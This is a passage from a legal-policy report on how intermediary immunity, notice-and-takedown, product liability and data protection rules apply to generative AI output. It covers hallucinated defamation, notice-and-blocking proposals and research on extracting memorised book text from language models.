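# Applying Internet-Era Law to Generative AI: Where Rules for Immunity, Takedown, Product Liability and Data Protection Fail

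## The four older regimes and what they assume

Generative AI is software that composes text, images, sound or video at a user's request. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which opened to the public in November 2022; Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are similar. These systems can cause harm by accusing a real person of a crime that never happened, reproducing pages of somebody's novel, or giving medical advice that injures a user who follows it. The person harmed then needs a legal rule that makes the company liable for the output.

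Legislators and judges made most of the available rules before generative AI existed. Four bodies of law come up most often, and courts and regulators have applied each of them to AI. Intermediary immunity frees an online service from liability for what other people post on it. Notice-and-takedown protects a service if it removes an unlawful item after a complaint identifies it. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective goods cause. Data protection law lets people demand that an organisation correct false data about them and, in some circumstances, delete their data.

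In this report, a host is a service that stores and shows material from someone else, such as a message board or a video site. A generator is a service whose model composes what the user receives. One company can be both. Leerssen (2024) notes in *Embedded GenAI on Social Media* that a service like ChatGPT may still act as a host for the prompts and files its users send.

### Immunity for what others post

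Under American defamation law, a newspaper that repeats a libel is liable as if it had made the statement first, while a newsstand or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the libel. In the 1990s judges had to decide which of the two an online service resembled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), a federal trial court in 1991 likened the early internet company CompuServe to a newsstand. Four years later a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy like a newspaper, because Prodigy ran screening software and had "Board Leaders" who deleted offensive posts. A service that moderated its boards therefore took on more liability than one that did not.

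Representative Christopher Cox called that result "backward", and in 1996 Congress adopted the amendment that he and Ron Wyden had proposed in response. Under subsection (c)(1) of *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, a court may not treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. In the ordinary case, a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible for it and Meta is not (Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*).

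Both definitions are broad, but the first widens the immunity and the second narrows it. An interactive computer service can be almost any online service, including a supplier of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". But the words "in whole or in part" mean that a service that helps to create a statement becomes a content provider for that statement, while it stays immune for the rest of what it carries. Under the courts' three-part test, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, a defendant is immune only if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from another content provider.

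*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) showed how far the immunity goes. In April 1995 someone posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to AOL, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one soon appeared. Zeran argued that AOL, once notified, was at least in the position of a newsstand that knows what it is selling. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so the immunity applies even after notice. It reasoned that liability based on knowledge would push services to restrict speech and discourage them from policing their own boards. Zeran could still have sued whoever posted the advertisements, but NPR's *The story of Section 230 goes back to an AOL troll* (2026)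 reports that nobody has ever identified that person.

Other appeals courts largely followed *Zeran*, but its reading of Section 230 is now less secure. Justice Clarence Thomas has suggested that the statute may leave distributor liability intact. In 2022 the Fourth Circuit itself held, in a case about background reports, that a claim treats a service as a publisher only if the claim depends on the content being improper.

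Congress also excluded several kinds of claims from the immunity from the start, including those under federal criminal law and intellectual property law, and in 2018 it excluded certain sex trafficking claims too. Because of the intellectual property exception, a different statute governs copyright owners' complaints against hosts.

### Safe harbours and notice-and-takedown

That statute is section 512, which Congress enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It creates a safe harbour, which protects a host only while the host meets the conditions in subsection (c) (U.S. Code, *Title 17—Copyrights*). The material must be on the service "at the direction of a user". If the host learns that the material infringes copyright, or learns of facts that make infringement apparent, it must remove the material or block access to it "expeditiously". The host must not profit directly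 from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, and it must name an agent to receive complaints.

To have legal effect, a copyright owner's notice must identify the work and the infringing material, and give the host enough information "to locate the material". A notice that fails substantially on these points does not count as evidence that the host knew of the infringement. The user who posted the material can send a counter-notice, after which the host must restore it within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Search engines have a parallel safe harbour in subsection (d), where the notice identifies a link instead of a stored file. Under subsection (m), none of this protection depends on the provider monitoring its service.

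The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. Sag (2017) argues in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* that in practice it made publication the default, leaving hosts with no reason to check whether an upload is lawful and little reason to check whether a complaint is justified. In 2008 YouTube removed several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements after doubtful copyright claims over short clips of debate footage. The campaign had a good fair use argument but no forum to make it in, and the videos were down for ten days. McCain's staff used the counter-notice procedure, but very few users do, and most removed material stays down.

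The European Union chose one safe harbour for every kind of unlawful content, from defamation to counterfeit goods. Article 14 of the *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) protects a host from liability for information "provided by a recipient of the service" as long as the host has no actual knowledge of illegality and acts quickly once it does. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough to end the protection. Article 15 forbids member states from imposing a general duty to monitor. But national authorities may order monitoring in a specific case, courts may order a host to end or prevent an infringement even where it owes no damages, and recital 48 allows states to require reasonable duties of care for detecting certain illegal activities.

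In 2022 the EU moved these rules into the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its final provisions, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5*, delete Articles 12 to 15 of the directive and redirect references to the DSA's Articles 4, 5, 6 and 8. Article 6 now contains the hosting safe harbour and Article 8 the ban on general monitoring, both in nearly the same words as before. Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, describe the Act as an overhaul that keeps the directive's key ideas and legal structures. The Act also adds procedure, such as the Article 16 requirement that hosts run a system for submitting notices that give the "exact electronic location" of an item, such as its URL (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022). A notice gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent provider could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

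Three of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, matter for generators. In the version that the Council of the European Union published, recital 17 confines the rules to stating when a provider cannot be liable, so a service outside the safe harbour is liable only if some other rule of EU or national law makes it so. Recital 18 withholds the exemption from information that the provider itself supplies and from a provider whose active role gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. Recital 22 requires specific knowledge, so a host does not lose protection merely because it knows in a general way that people also use its service for illegal material.

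### Strict liability for defective products

Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. American courts adopted it for defective goods in the 1960s, reasoning that a manufacturer can bear and spread the cost of an injury better than the injured person can. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise case law, distinguished three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is an error in making one unit, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design, so every unit has it. Courts usually test for one by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

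Europe followed in 1985 with Council Directive 85/374. It defined a product as any movable thing, plus electricity, and called a product defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts judge the product by expectations when the producer put it into circulation, and the producer has a defence if the defect probably did not exist then. A better product released later does not make the earlier one defective.

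These rules fit information poorly, and courts mostly did not apply them to it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. The book had no physical defect, and the judges feared that liability without fault for ideas would deter people from sharing them. But earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, which the judges explained by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use more than read. They added that software that fails to do what its makers designed it for might belong in the same group. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021), where an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to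 leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when the columnist meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice could not sue under the 1985 directive, because the advice was a service and not part of the newspaper as a product.

European legislators drew the same line between goods and online services. The European Union's e-commerce directive covers online activities and leaves safety standards and liability for goods to other legislation, and recital 11 preserves the 1985 directive by name. In the United States the two regimes began to overlap when plaintiffs sued over the design of social networks. The Congressional Research Service contrasts two appeals court rulings. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that MySpace should have built in safety measures to protect minors, because it saw the claim as another way of holding the site liable for users' messages. In 2021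 the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that a Snap filter displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving, because the claim concerned Snap's conduct as a manufacturer and Snap could have fixed the filter without changing anything its users wrote.

### Accuracy and erasure of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, places its duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 5(1)(d), the controller must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives individuals a right to rectification, and Article 17 a right to erasure on listed grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The exceptions to erasure include freedom of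 expression. Article 19 requires the controller to tell anyone it gave the data to about corrections and deletions, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The ruling that brought erasure to the internet is older than the GDPR. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about a forced sale of property over social security debts, both naming Mario Costeja González, and later put them online. In 2009 Costeja asked the newspaper to remove the pages because the matter was long over, according to *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* from Inimõiguste giid, an Estonian guide to human rights law. The newspaper refused because it had published the notices lawfully. Costeja then turned to Google, and in 2010 to the Spanish data protection authority. The authority rejected the request about the newspaper's pages but upheld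 the one about Google's links, according to Digital Watch's *Google Spain SL and Google Inc. v. Agencia Española*.

Google went to court, and the Spanish judges referred the case to the CJEU. In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, decided on 13 May 2014 under the data protection directive of 1995, the Grand Chamber held that the operator of a search engine is a controller. Lexgo's *Google is a data controller* explains that a person whose name brings up a link to a page about them may therefore ask the operator directly to remove the link and, if it refuses, go to the authorities. The page itself can stay where it is. Nobody in the case disputed that the notices were true. The remedy was narrow and well suited to an index of links, since it removed only two links from the results for one name.

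The e-commerce directive leaves data protection to separate legislation. A company can therefore have a safe harbour for what its users post and still owe duties as a data controller.

### How a generative model produces output

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by feeding it text, having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and shifting the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. The finished parameters reflect patterns across all of that text, and no separate record holds what the model can produce about a particular dentist in Leeds. Even so, models can reproduce some passages of their training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation. They also produce false claims that appear in none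 of their sources, which many people call hallucinations.

To write an answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

It then samples one token, drawing it at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. The temperature, *T*, makes the draw more varied when it is high and more predictable when it is low. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Suppose a question about a local politician leads to a false accusation in one answer out of a thousand. Someone who checks by asking twenty times has about a 98 per cent chance of never seeing the accusation, but if 50,000 people ask, around fifty of them will read it. Most image generators also use chance, starting with random noise and refining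 it step by step towards a picture that matches the request. Brown points out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has set certain boundaries for Gemini but cannot predict each response.

Most commercial services add other software around the model. Retrieval software fetches documents, often from the web, when a user asks a question, and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Those documents have addresses and authors, but the model's answer may combine several of them or add something that none of them contains. A separate output filter checks each response and can block or change it before the user sees it. Operators can alter a filter within hours without changing the model, whereas changing the model's parameters requires further training or direct editing. Operators also often replace the model while keeping the same product name.

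### Legal transplants and six assumptions

In comparative law, a legal transplant is the use of a rule outside the society where it developed. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, used the term in a 1974 book of that title and argued that borrowing is the most common way law changes. Rules of Roman law served medieval merchants and modern states that had little in common with Rome, so a rule evidently need not match the society that uses it. Gunther Teubner, a German sociologist of law, objected to the term in 1998 because he thought a borrowed rule does not settle in as a transplanted organ would. His example was the European duty of good faith in consumer contracts, which Britain had to adopt. He described such a rule as an irritant, which lawyers reinterpret to suit their own habits and which changes some of those habits in turn.

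Watson and Teubner were writing about rules that cross borders. Section 230 and the GDPR have stayed in their own jurisdictions while the technology they govern has changed, so the comparison is a useful analogy. If Watson is right, a judge may be able to apply an old text to a generator with little trouble. If Teubner is right, words such as "remove", "product" and "erase" will come to mean something else when courts apply them to one. Which happens depends on the assumptions behind each rule. The first two assumptions below appear in the wording of the statutes. The other four are inferences from the duties the rules impose and the reasons lawmakers and judges gave for them.

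1. Someone else wrote the material. Section 230 protects a service only for information from "another" provider, section 512(c) for storage at a user's direction, and the DSA for information from a recipient of the service. Ershad Tavanadoost (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI*, traces the European rules to a time when online companies mostly gave access to information and did not create it. The assumption also does some work for the victim: if the service is immune, there is an author to sue, at least in principle.

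2. The material is a stored item with an address. Copyright notices must help the host to find the file, and a counter-notice must state where it was before the host removed it. Under Article 9 of the DSA an authority's order against illegal content likewise has to let the provider locate it, for example by an exact URL.

3. Removing the item ends the harm. Takedown is worth having only if the material does not come straight back. This was never wholly true of hosts, as the second advertisement with Zeran's number showed, but there a person had to post it again.

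4. The service cannot be expected to know before someone tells it. In the CompuServe case the judge thought it no more feasible for the company to examine every publication it carried than for any other distributor. The bans on general monitoring duties rest on similar reasoning, and it concerns a company facing a flood of other people's material.

5. A product has a design that is fixed when the maker sells it, and it is distinct from the information it conveys. The 1985 directive looks to the moment of circulation, and *Winter* and *Krone* separate the printed object from the advice inside it. The charts were already an exception to the second half.

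6. Personal data sit in records that the controller can find, correct and delete. Rectification under the GDPR presupposes that the controller can tell which data are wrong and change them, and erasure that it can tell when they are gone. In *Google Spain* both the newspaper's pages and Google's links met that description.

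## What legal scholars conclude from the texts

Within months of ChatGPT's release, legal scholars were arguing over the first of these assumptions, that someone else wrote the material. Much of the American debate dates from 2023, when no court had yet ruled on a chatbot's output, so scholars worked from the wording of Section 230 and from older cases about search engines and web forms. They also had a remark Justice Neil Gorsuch made at a Supreme Court hearing that year about YouTube's recommendations. He observed that artificial intelligence now "generates poetry", and suggested that this goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, which are functions the statute lists. But he was only questioning a lawyer, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

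### The case for immunity

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She reasoned that ChatGPT learned from other people's web pages and produces nothing until a user types a prompt, so everything in an answer comes from "another" content provider and the company merely processes it.

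Miers relied on the test courts use to distinguish processing content from creating it. A service becomes a content provider when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In the leading case, from 2008, the Ninth Circuit denied the flat-sharing site Roommates.com immunity for drop-down menus that allegedly led users to give discriminatory answers, but upheld it for an open box marked "additional comments". Miers compared ChatGPT to the open box because it neither requires nor encourages unlawful requests. For ChatGPT's answers, she cited rulings that protected search engines' automatic extracts from web pages and their autocomplete suggestions.

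Those extracts reproduce text that somebody put on a page, but a hallucination, or fabricated statement, has no such original. When a reader raised a similar problem in the comments under the article, Miers replied that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that the better one treats the user who writes the prompt as the creator. However, the user doesn't always supply the false claim. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives the example of a user who types "What crimes has Brian Lee committed?" The prompt contains a name and a question, and the model adds the accusation.

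Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her mind. She says in Brown's article that chatbots "generate speech that expresses the developers' own editorial framing". This makes their providers at least partial creators of that speech, so Section 230 doesn't protect them, though Miers expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

Some authors still read Section 230 as covering generative AI. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* describes an article in which Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer, reaches that conclusion because the outputs stem from users' prompts. Shaheen calls the result overbroad and harmful, and would protect only companies that take steps to prevent harm. Veronica Arias of the University of Pennsylvania argues that the platform cannot be the speaker because all the content comes from third parties,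 but wants policymakers rather than courts to take the lead.

### The case against

Perault's *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* argued in 2023 that the immunity does not extend to certain uses of generative AI, because a model that helps write an answer is its co-creator and the statute treats anyone responsible "in part" for creating content as a content provider. Perault did not entirely welcome this, because without immunity companies would face suits under every state's laws and might restrict their products or withdraw them from some states. Small firms also could not afford the legal bills that Google and Microsoft can.

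In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, published on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh argues from the statute's text that a libel suit over a fabricated statement treats the AI company as the publisher of information that the company itself helped to create. It makes no difference that the model learned every word from other people, because human writers did too. A blogger who took each word of a libel from a different web page would still be responsible for it.

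Volokh adds two arguments based on the law's purpose. First, readers recognise a blog post as the blogger's speech, even when they find it through Google, but they judge a chatbot's answer by the chatbot's reputation. Second, when a host is immune, the victim can at least in theory sue the author, whereas immunity for a statement the chatbot fabricated would leave nobody to sue. Brown raises the possibility of treating the chatbot as the separate "information content provider", but this would also leave the victim with nobody to sue because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, a chatbot is not a person and has no money.

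The two legislators who wrote Section 230 agree that it does not cover generative AI. In *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots* (2023), Cox told Marketplace that the law rests on the premise that content creators are liable for their own speech, and that ChatGPT plainly creates some original content. American courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a statute decades after its passage, so Cox's opinion is only about as persuasive as his reasons, which are much the same as Volokh's.

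In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. They presented it as a clarification, but Henderson and colleagues remark that the need for a bill suggests that existing law might protect AI.

### How much the model adds

Henderson and colleagues argue that generative systems lie on a spectrum between a search engine and a creative writer, and that immunity should depend on where a particular output falls rather than be granted or denied to all of them. A system that can only quote is close to a search engine, while a language model that composes from its training alone is usually far from one. Systems that retrieve sources fall in between, because their answers have some connection to other people's pages but may contain claims that appear on none of them.

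This approach gives companies some odd incentives, as those who proposed it acknowledge. Developers often hire people to write model answers and rate the system's responses, which reduces harmful output. The more of this work a company does, the more the output looks like its own content, which the law attributes to the service itself. A company that passes on horrific third-party text unchanged might be immune, while one that trains its model to avoid such text might not be. Section 230 was supposed to end this problem, which Prodigy faced in 1995. Relying more heavily on other people's text also weakens a company's fair use defence in copyright, where Section 230 offers no protection.

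Henderson and colleagues would soften this with subsection (c)(2), which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. They would read it to mean that an effort to remove false speech cannot by itself increase a company's liability. But they doubt that courts would extend it to a model whose messages the company wrote by hand.

Derek Bambauer, a law professor, and Mihai Surdeanu, a computer scientist, come closer to Miers's original position. In *Authorbots* (2023), they expect Section 230 to protect services built on ChatGPT "in many cases". They ask whether the model's answer contains new meaning. If the model only repackages a claim already in its training data, it does what publishers have always done, and most precedents protect that.

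In *Generative AI Is Doomed*, which Brown quotes, Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suggests that the law might treat the model and the prompting user as "some kind of co-creators", a hybrid status with no clear precedent. Under the wording of Section 230, that status would not restore the company's immunity, because "in whole or in part" allows one statement to have several content providers. It could still affect who has to pay. If a user asks for a story about a robbery by a man named Brian Lee and then circulates it as fact, Henderson and colleagues would hold the user liable and not the company. Miers, too, finds it hard to justify holding a company liable if it took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got round them.

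### Stored information and generated answers in the DSA

The European definition is narrower. Under Article 3 of the DSA, a host stores information "provided by, and at the request of", a user. Leerssen considers the output of ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney "quite clearly ineligible" for the safe harbour, because the user did not provide it. Philipp Hacker and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that users request information through their prompts but can hardly be said to provide it. They also cited a CJEU ruling on eBay, under which a host can lose its protection merely by promoting its users' offers, and argued that a company whose model writes the text is much more deeply involved.

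As a counter-argument, Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, suggest that an output could be read as "provided" by the user whose query prompted it, though they don't adopt this reading. It requires "provided by" to mean "caused by", in which case the further words "at the request of" would add very little.

In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) concede that outputs do not meet the definition and look instead at what ChatGPT stores. Users can return to old conversations and continue them, so by writing a prompt they implicitly ask the company to store it. A paying user can also build a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with added instructions and files, and publish it for others to use. In that case, the user explicitly asks for storage. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that because strangers can find and use a published custom GPT, this part of the service is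 an online platform, the DSA's term for a host that also disseminates information to the public.

They also classify ChatGPT as an online search engine. The definition covers services that search "in principle, all websites" and return results "in any format", which fits ChatGPT when it searches the web. Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act supports this, since it mentions chatbots that search websites and combine what they find. Lorente and Gardhouse extend the argument to ChatGPT without web access, arguing that a model's parameters function as an index. This claim is much weaker, because a model answering from its parameters does not search any websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that a fixed set of training data arguably puts a system outside the definition.

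Lorente and Gardhouse therefore call ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform. They disagree with Leerssen less than it appears, because their argument is about whether the company owes the DSA's duties, above all the duty of very large services to assess and reduce systemic risks. The safe harbour protects particular items of information, and hosting a user's prompt does not make a company the host of its own reply. They leave open whether the logic of the safe harbour makes sense for systems that produce their own output. The status of search engines is also uncertain, because the DSA does not specify which of its three liability exemptions, if any, applies to them. A Council proposal to give them the caching exemption was not adopted.

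In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Bassini of Tilburg University and Andrea Palumbo start from the same difficulty. The user provides only the prompt, so a generator resembles a content provider, and content providers have never had the intermediaries' exemption. Bassini and Palumbo would still apply the DSA, or a special regime modelled on it, as a "stick-and-carrot" arrangement. AI companies would have to handle notices and manage risks, and in return would get the favourable liability rules. This is a proposal about what the law should be, and they admit that the DSA fits generative AI poorly.

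The line is harder to draw when a social network builds a generator into its own site. Leerssen's example is Imagine, a Meta tool that creates pictures for Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta's model makes the picture, but a user decides whether to publish it, so Leerssen thinks the safe harbour could still apply in many cases. The safe harbour would be harder to defend for a tool that alters a live video stream, because the user may have no chance to check the result first.

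### One false sentence with four origins

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user, "Jane Roe, the accountant, stole money from her employer in 2015." The table shows how the legal position depends on where the statement came from.

| Origin of the sentence | What exists outside the model | Immunity under Section 230 | Hosting safe harbour in the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Verbatim quotation | A blog post with the same sentence | Yes | Only if search engines have it and the chatbot counts as one |
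| (b) Fair summary | A long blog post making the same accusation | Probably | Doubtful, even for a search engine |
| (c) Merger of two records | An accurate report about a different Jane Roe who did steal, and an accurate page about the accountant | Probably not | No |
| (d) Pure invention | Nothing | No, on most readings | No |

In the United States, version (a) causes little dispute. Volokh notes that courts have protected even people who paste someone else's online text into their own posts. Roe can still sue the blogger. Henderson and colleagues make an exception for quotations that mislead because of where the system puts them. They describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with the "Do Not Do This" part of a medical page. Bambauer and Surdeanu point out that if the model wrote the sentence without retrieval, it may have reproduced the blog post from its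 training data or arrived at the same words independently, and ChatGPT keeps no record that would show which.

The scholars first disagree over version (b). Bambauer and Surdeanu would expect immunity because the summary adds no new claim, and Volokh concedes in a footnote that an accurate summary "may still be immune". Henderson and colleagues are less sure, and would look at how much of the wording came from the source and how much from the model. Cox has said that an immune service "must not have contributed to the creation or development" of the content. Taken literally, this would deny protection even to a fair summary.

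In version (c) both sources are accurate, and the falsehood arises only when the model joins them. Bambauer and Surdeanu put answers that combine unrelated information in the same category as invented ones, and Volokh's example of the blogger who borrows words leads to the same result. The company's best precedent is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), one of the search cases on which Miers relied. Google's extract placed Colin O'Kroley's name directly after words from an unrelated case of indecency with a child, and Google was still immune. But Google showed fragments of an existing page, separated by dots, while the chatbot produces a complete sentence calling the accountant a thief. Roe also has no one else to sue, since neither source said anything false about her.

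For version (d), the company has to argue that the user created the accusation by asking about Roe. Shaheen's reading of the statute would allow this argument. Volokh, Perault, Cox, Henderson and colleagues, and Bambauer and Surdeanu would all treat the accusation as the company's own content, and Miers presumably would too today.

Under the DSA, even the verbatim quotation is a problem. Section 230 protects information from any other content provider, so it does not matter whether the blogger has ever used the chatbot. The DSA requires that a recipient of the service provided the information for storage, and the blogger did not ask the chatbot company to store anything. If a user instead writes the accusation into the instructions of a published custom GPT, then on Lorente and Gardhouse's reading the company hosts those instructions and could keep its protection for them by removing them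 promptly after a complaint. The answers that the custom GPT composes would still raise the original difficulty.

### Notice-and-blocking

Losing immunity does not by itself make a company liable. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and a private person must usually prove at least negligence. A chatbot's designers do not know what it will say about a particular person. Henderson and colleagues therefore fear that the rules on state of mind may leave no one liable for some harmful output.

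Volokh's answer is to supply the knowledge through a complaint. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, also on The Volokh Conspiracy, he describes a procedure for cases like that of R.R., a man about whom a chatbot had invented a federal prosecution and quotations from the press:

1. The person tells the company which statement is false and gives reasons. R.R. could point out that the quotations do not appear in the publications named, and that there is no record of a prosecution.
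2. An employee checks. For R.R. this would take a search on Google and one in a news database.
3. If the statement is false or probably false, the company adds it to a table of assertions that the system must not produce.
4. An output filter compares each new answer with the table and deletes anything that matches before the user sees it. The model itself stays as it was.
5. If the company does not do this fairly promptly and the system repeats the statement, the company is now acting with knowledge or recklessness, and even a public figure can win.

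Under notice-and-blocking, a company would avoid liability for knowing falsehood if, and only if, it took reasonable steps to block the false statement, though it could still face claims of negligent design. Volokh compares the company to a newspaper reporter who is told by the subject of a story that it is wrong and prints it without checking. He also compares it to bookshops and newsstands, which can be liable once they have been notified. *Zeran* refused to extend that liability to online hosts, so notice-and-blocking works only if Section 230 does not cover the generator.

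An ordinary takedown complaint identifies a file that can be removed. Henderson and colleagues note that a chatbot writes each answer anew, so there is usually "nothing to 'take down'", and they would confine takedown to output that persists, such as text posted on a site. Volokh's filter would have to recognise an accusation even when the wording is new. He accepts that it would sometimes block harmless sentences about R.R. and sometimes miss a paraphrase of the libel, but he asks only for reasonable steps. He would also make the company prove that filtering is impracticable, given OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates in a simulated bar exam. He is not very worried about people who deliberately evade the filter, because they will probably know that the result is unreliable. In the full article, *Large Libel Models?* (2023), he acknowledges that lay judges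 and juries may have to evaluate complicated claims about which designs are feasible.

False complaints are a more serious objection. A person with a real conviction has a strong motive to deny it, and Volokh himself has documented people who faked lawsuits and judgments to get true information removed from the internet. His proposal partly avoids this problem because he is inclined not to make the company investigate when a credible source made the accusation and the subject disputes it. The duty therefore mainly concerns quotations and records that a search can show to be missing. The proposal works less well for accusations that would leave no public record even if they were true, such as harassment in a small firm, because a search that finds nothing is then little evidence that the accusation is false.

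Henderson and colleagues support some form of notice procedure with safeguards against such abuse. They would drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI speech and ask instead whether the company designed its system by standard practices for reducing false statements, with a safe harbour for companies that did. They warn that heavier liability could produce systems that say only flattering things about people, or nothing, and so conceal the truth about a sexual predator. A proposal published by the James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, is far more generous to companies and would make notice part of the test for immunity itself. A language model's provider would count as a content provider only if a claimant met every condition on a list, including concrete injury and the provider's unreasonable failure to act after notice. A company could then never be liable for harm a fabricated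 statement did before anyone complained.

The DSA's notices do not suit generated text, because they must give an item's exact electronic location. A ChatGPT conversation has a web address only if the user creates a link to share it. Bassini and Palumbo want generators to handle notices but do not explain how a notice would identify an answer that the system has not yet generated. The notice could describe the false assertion, as in Volokh's table.

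### What the wording leaves to judges

Close reading can rule out some arguments. An American company cannot escape responsibility just by showing that the user contributed too, and a European user who asks for a text has not provided it in any normal sense of the word. But Section 230 does not define "development", so reading it cannot show how much paraphrasing makes a company a developer. The Regulatory Review reports that Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota considers the statute deeply ambiguous and thinks a narrow ruling would prompt Congress to say what it wants. The law can attribute an output to the tool, the user or the developer. Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones think each choice promotes different values, and that lawmakers should decide which values to promote before they regulate.

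Courts also have to decide who must prove where a sentence came from. If Roe has to show that no source contained the accusation, the company benefits from keeping no records. If the company has to produce the source, it will seldom be immune when its model generated the sentence without retrieving one. In Europe, the CJEU would have to decide whether using a chat service amounts to a request for storage, and whether a search engine is a host. In the United States, the question of immunity was still open in May 2026, when the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) described Section 230 as "becoming a battleground" over harm from generative AI.

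## Experiments on removing content from a model

Volokh's notice-and-blocking screens a model's answers but leaves the model itself unchanged. A novelist whose book a chatbot can recite, or a person who asks for erasure under the GDPR, may want the book or the personal data removed from the model. Computer scientists have spent several years testing whether a provider can do this for one work, one fact or one person.

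### What models memorise

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often treat as the same thing. A model has memorised a passage if its parameters store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that passage in its output. Extracting a passage proves that the model memorised it, but a failed attempt is little evidence that it didn't, because a better method may still work.

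The standard test takes 100 tokens from a known text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, which is long enough to rule out coincidence in most cases. But models choose their words partly at random, so one attempt says little about how often the passage would appear. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated a probability. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*₅₀ are the tokens that follow in the book, the chance of an exact continuation is

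*p* = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*₅₀ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*₄₉)

This probability is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least one in a thousand, which requires an average chance of about 87 per cent per token.

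They ran this test on 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. The researchers moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time. As a control, they tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in them came close to the threshold.

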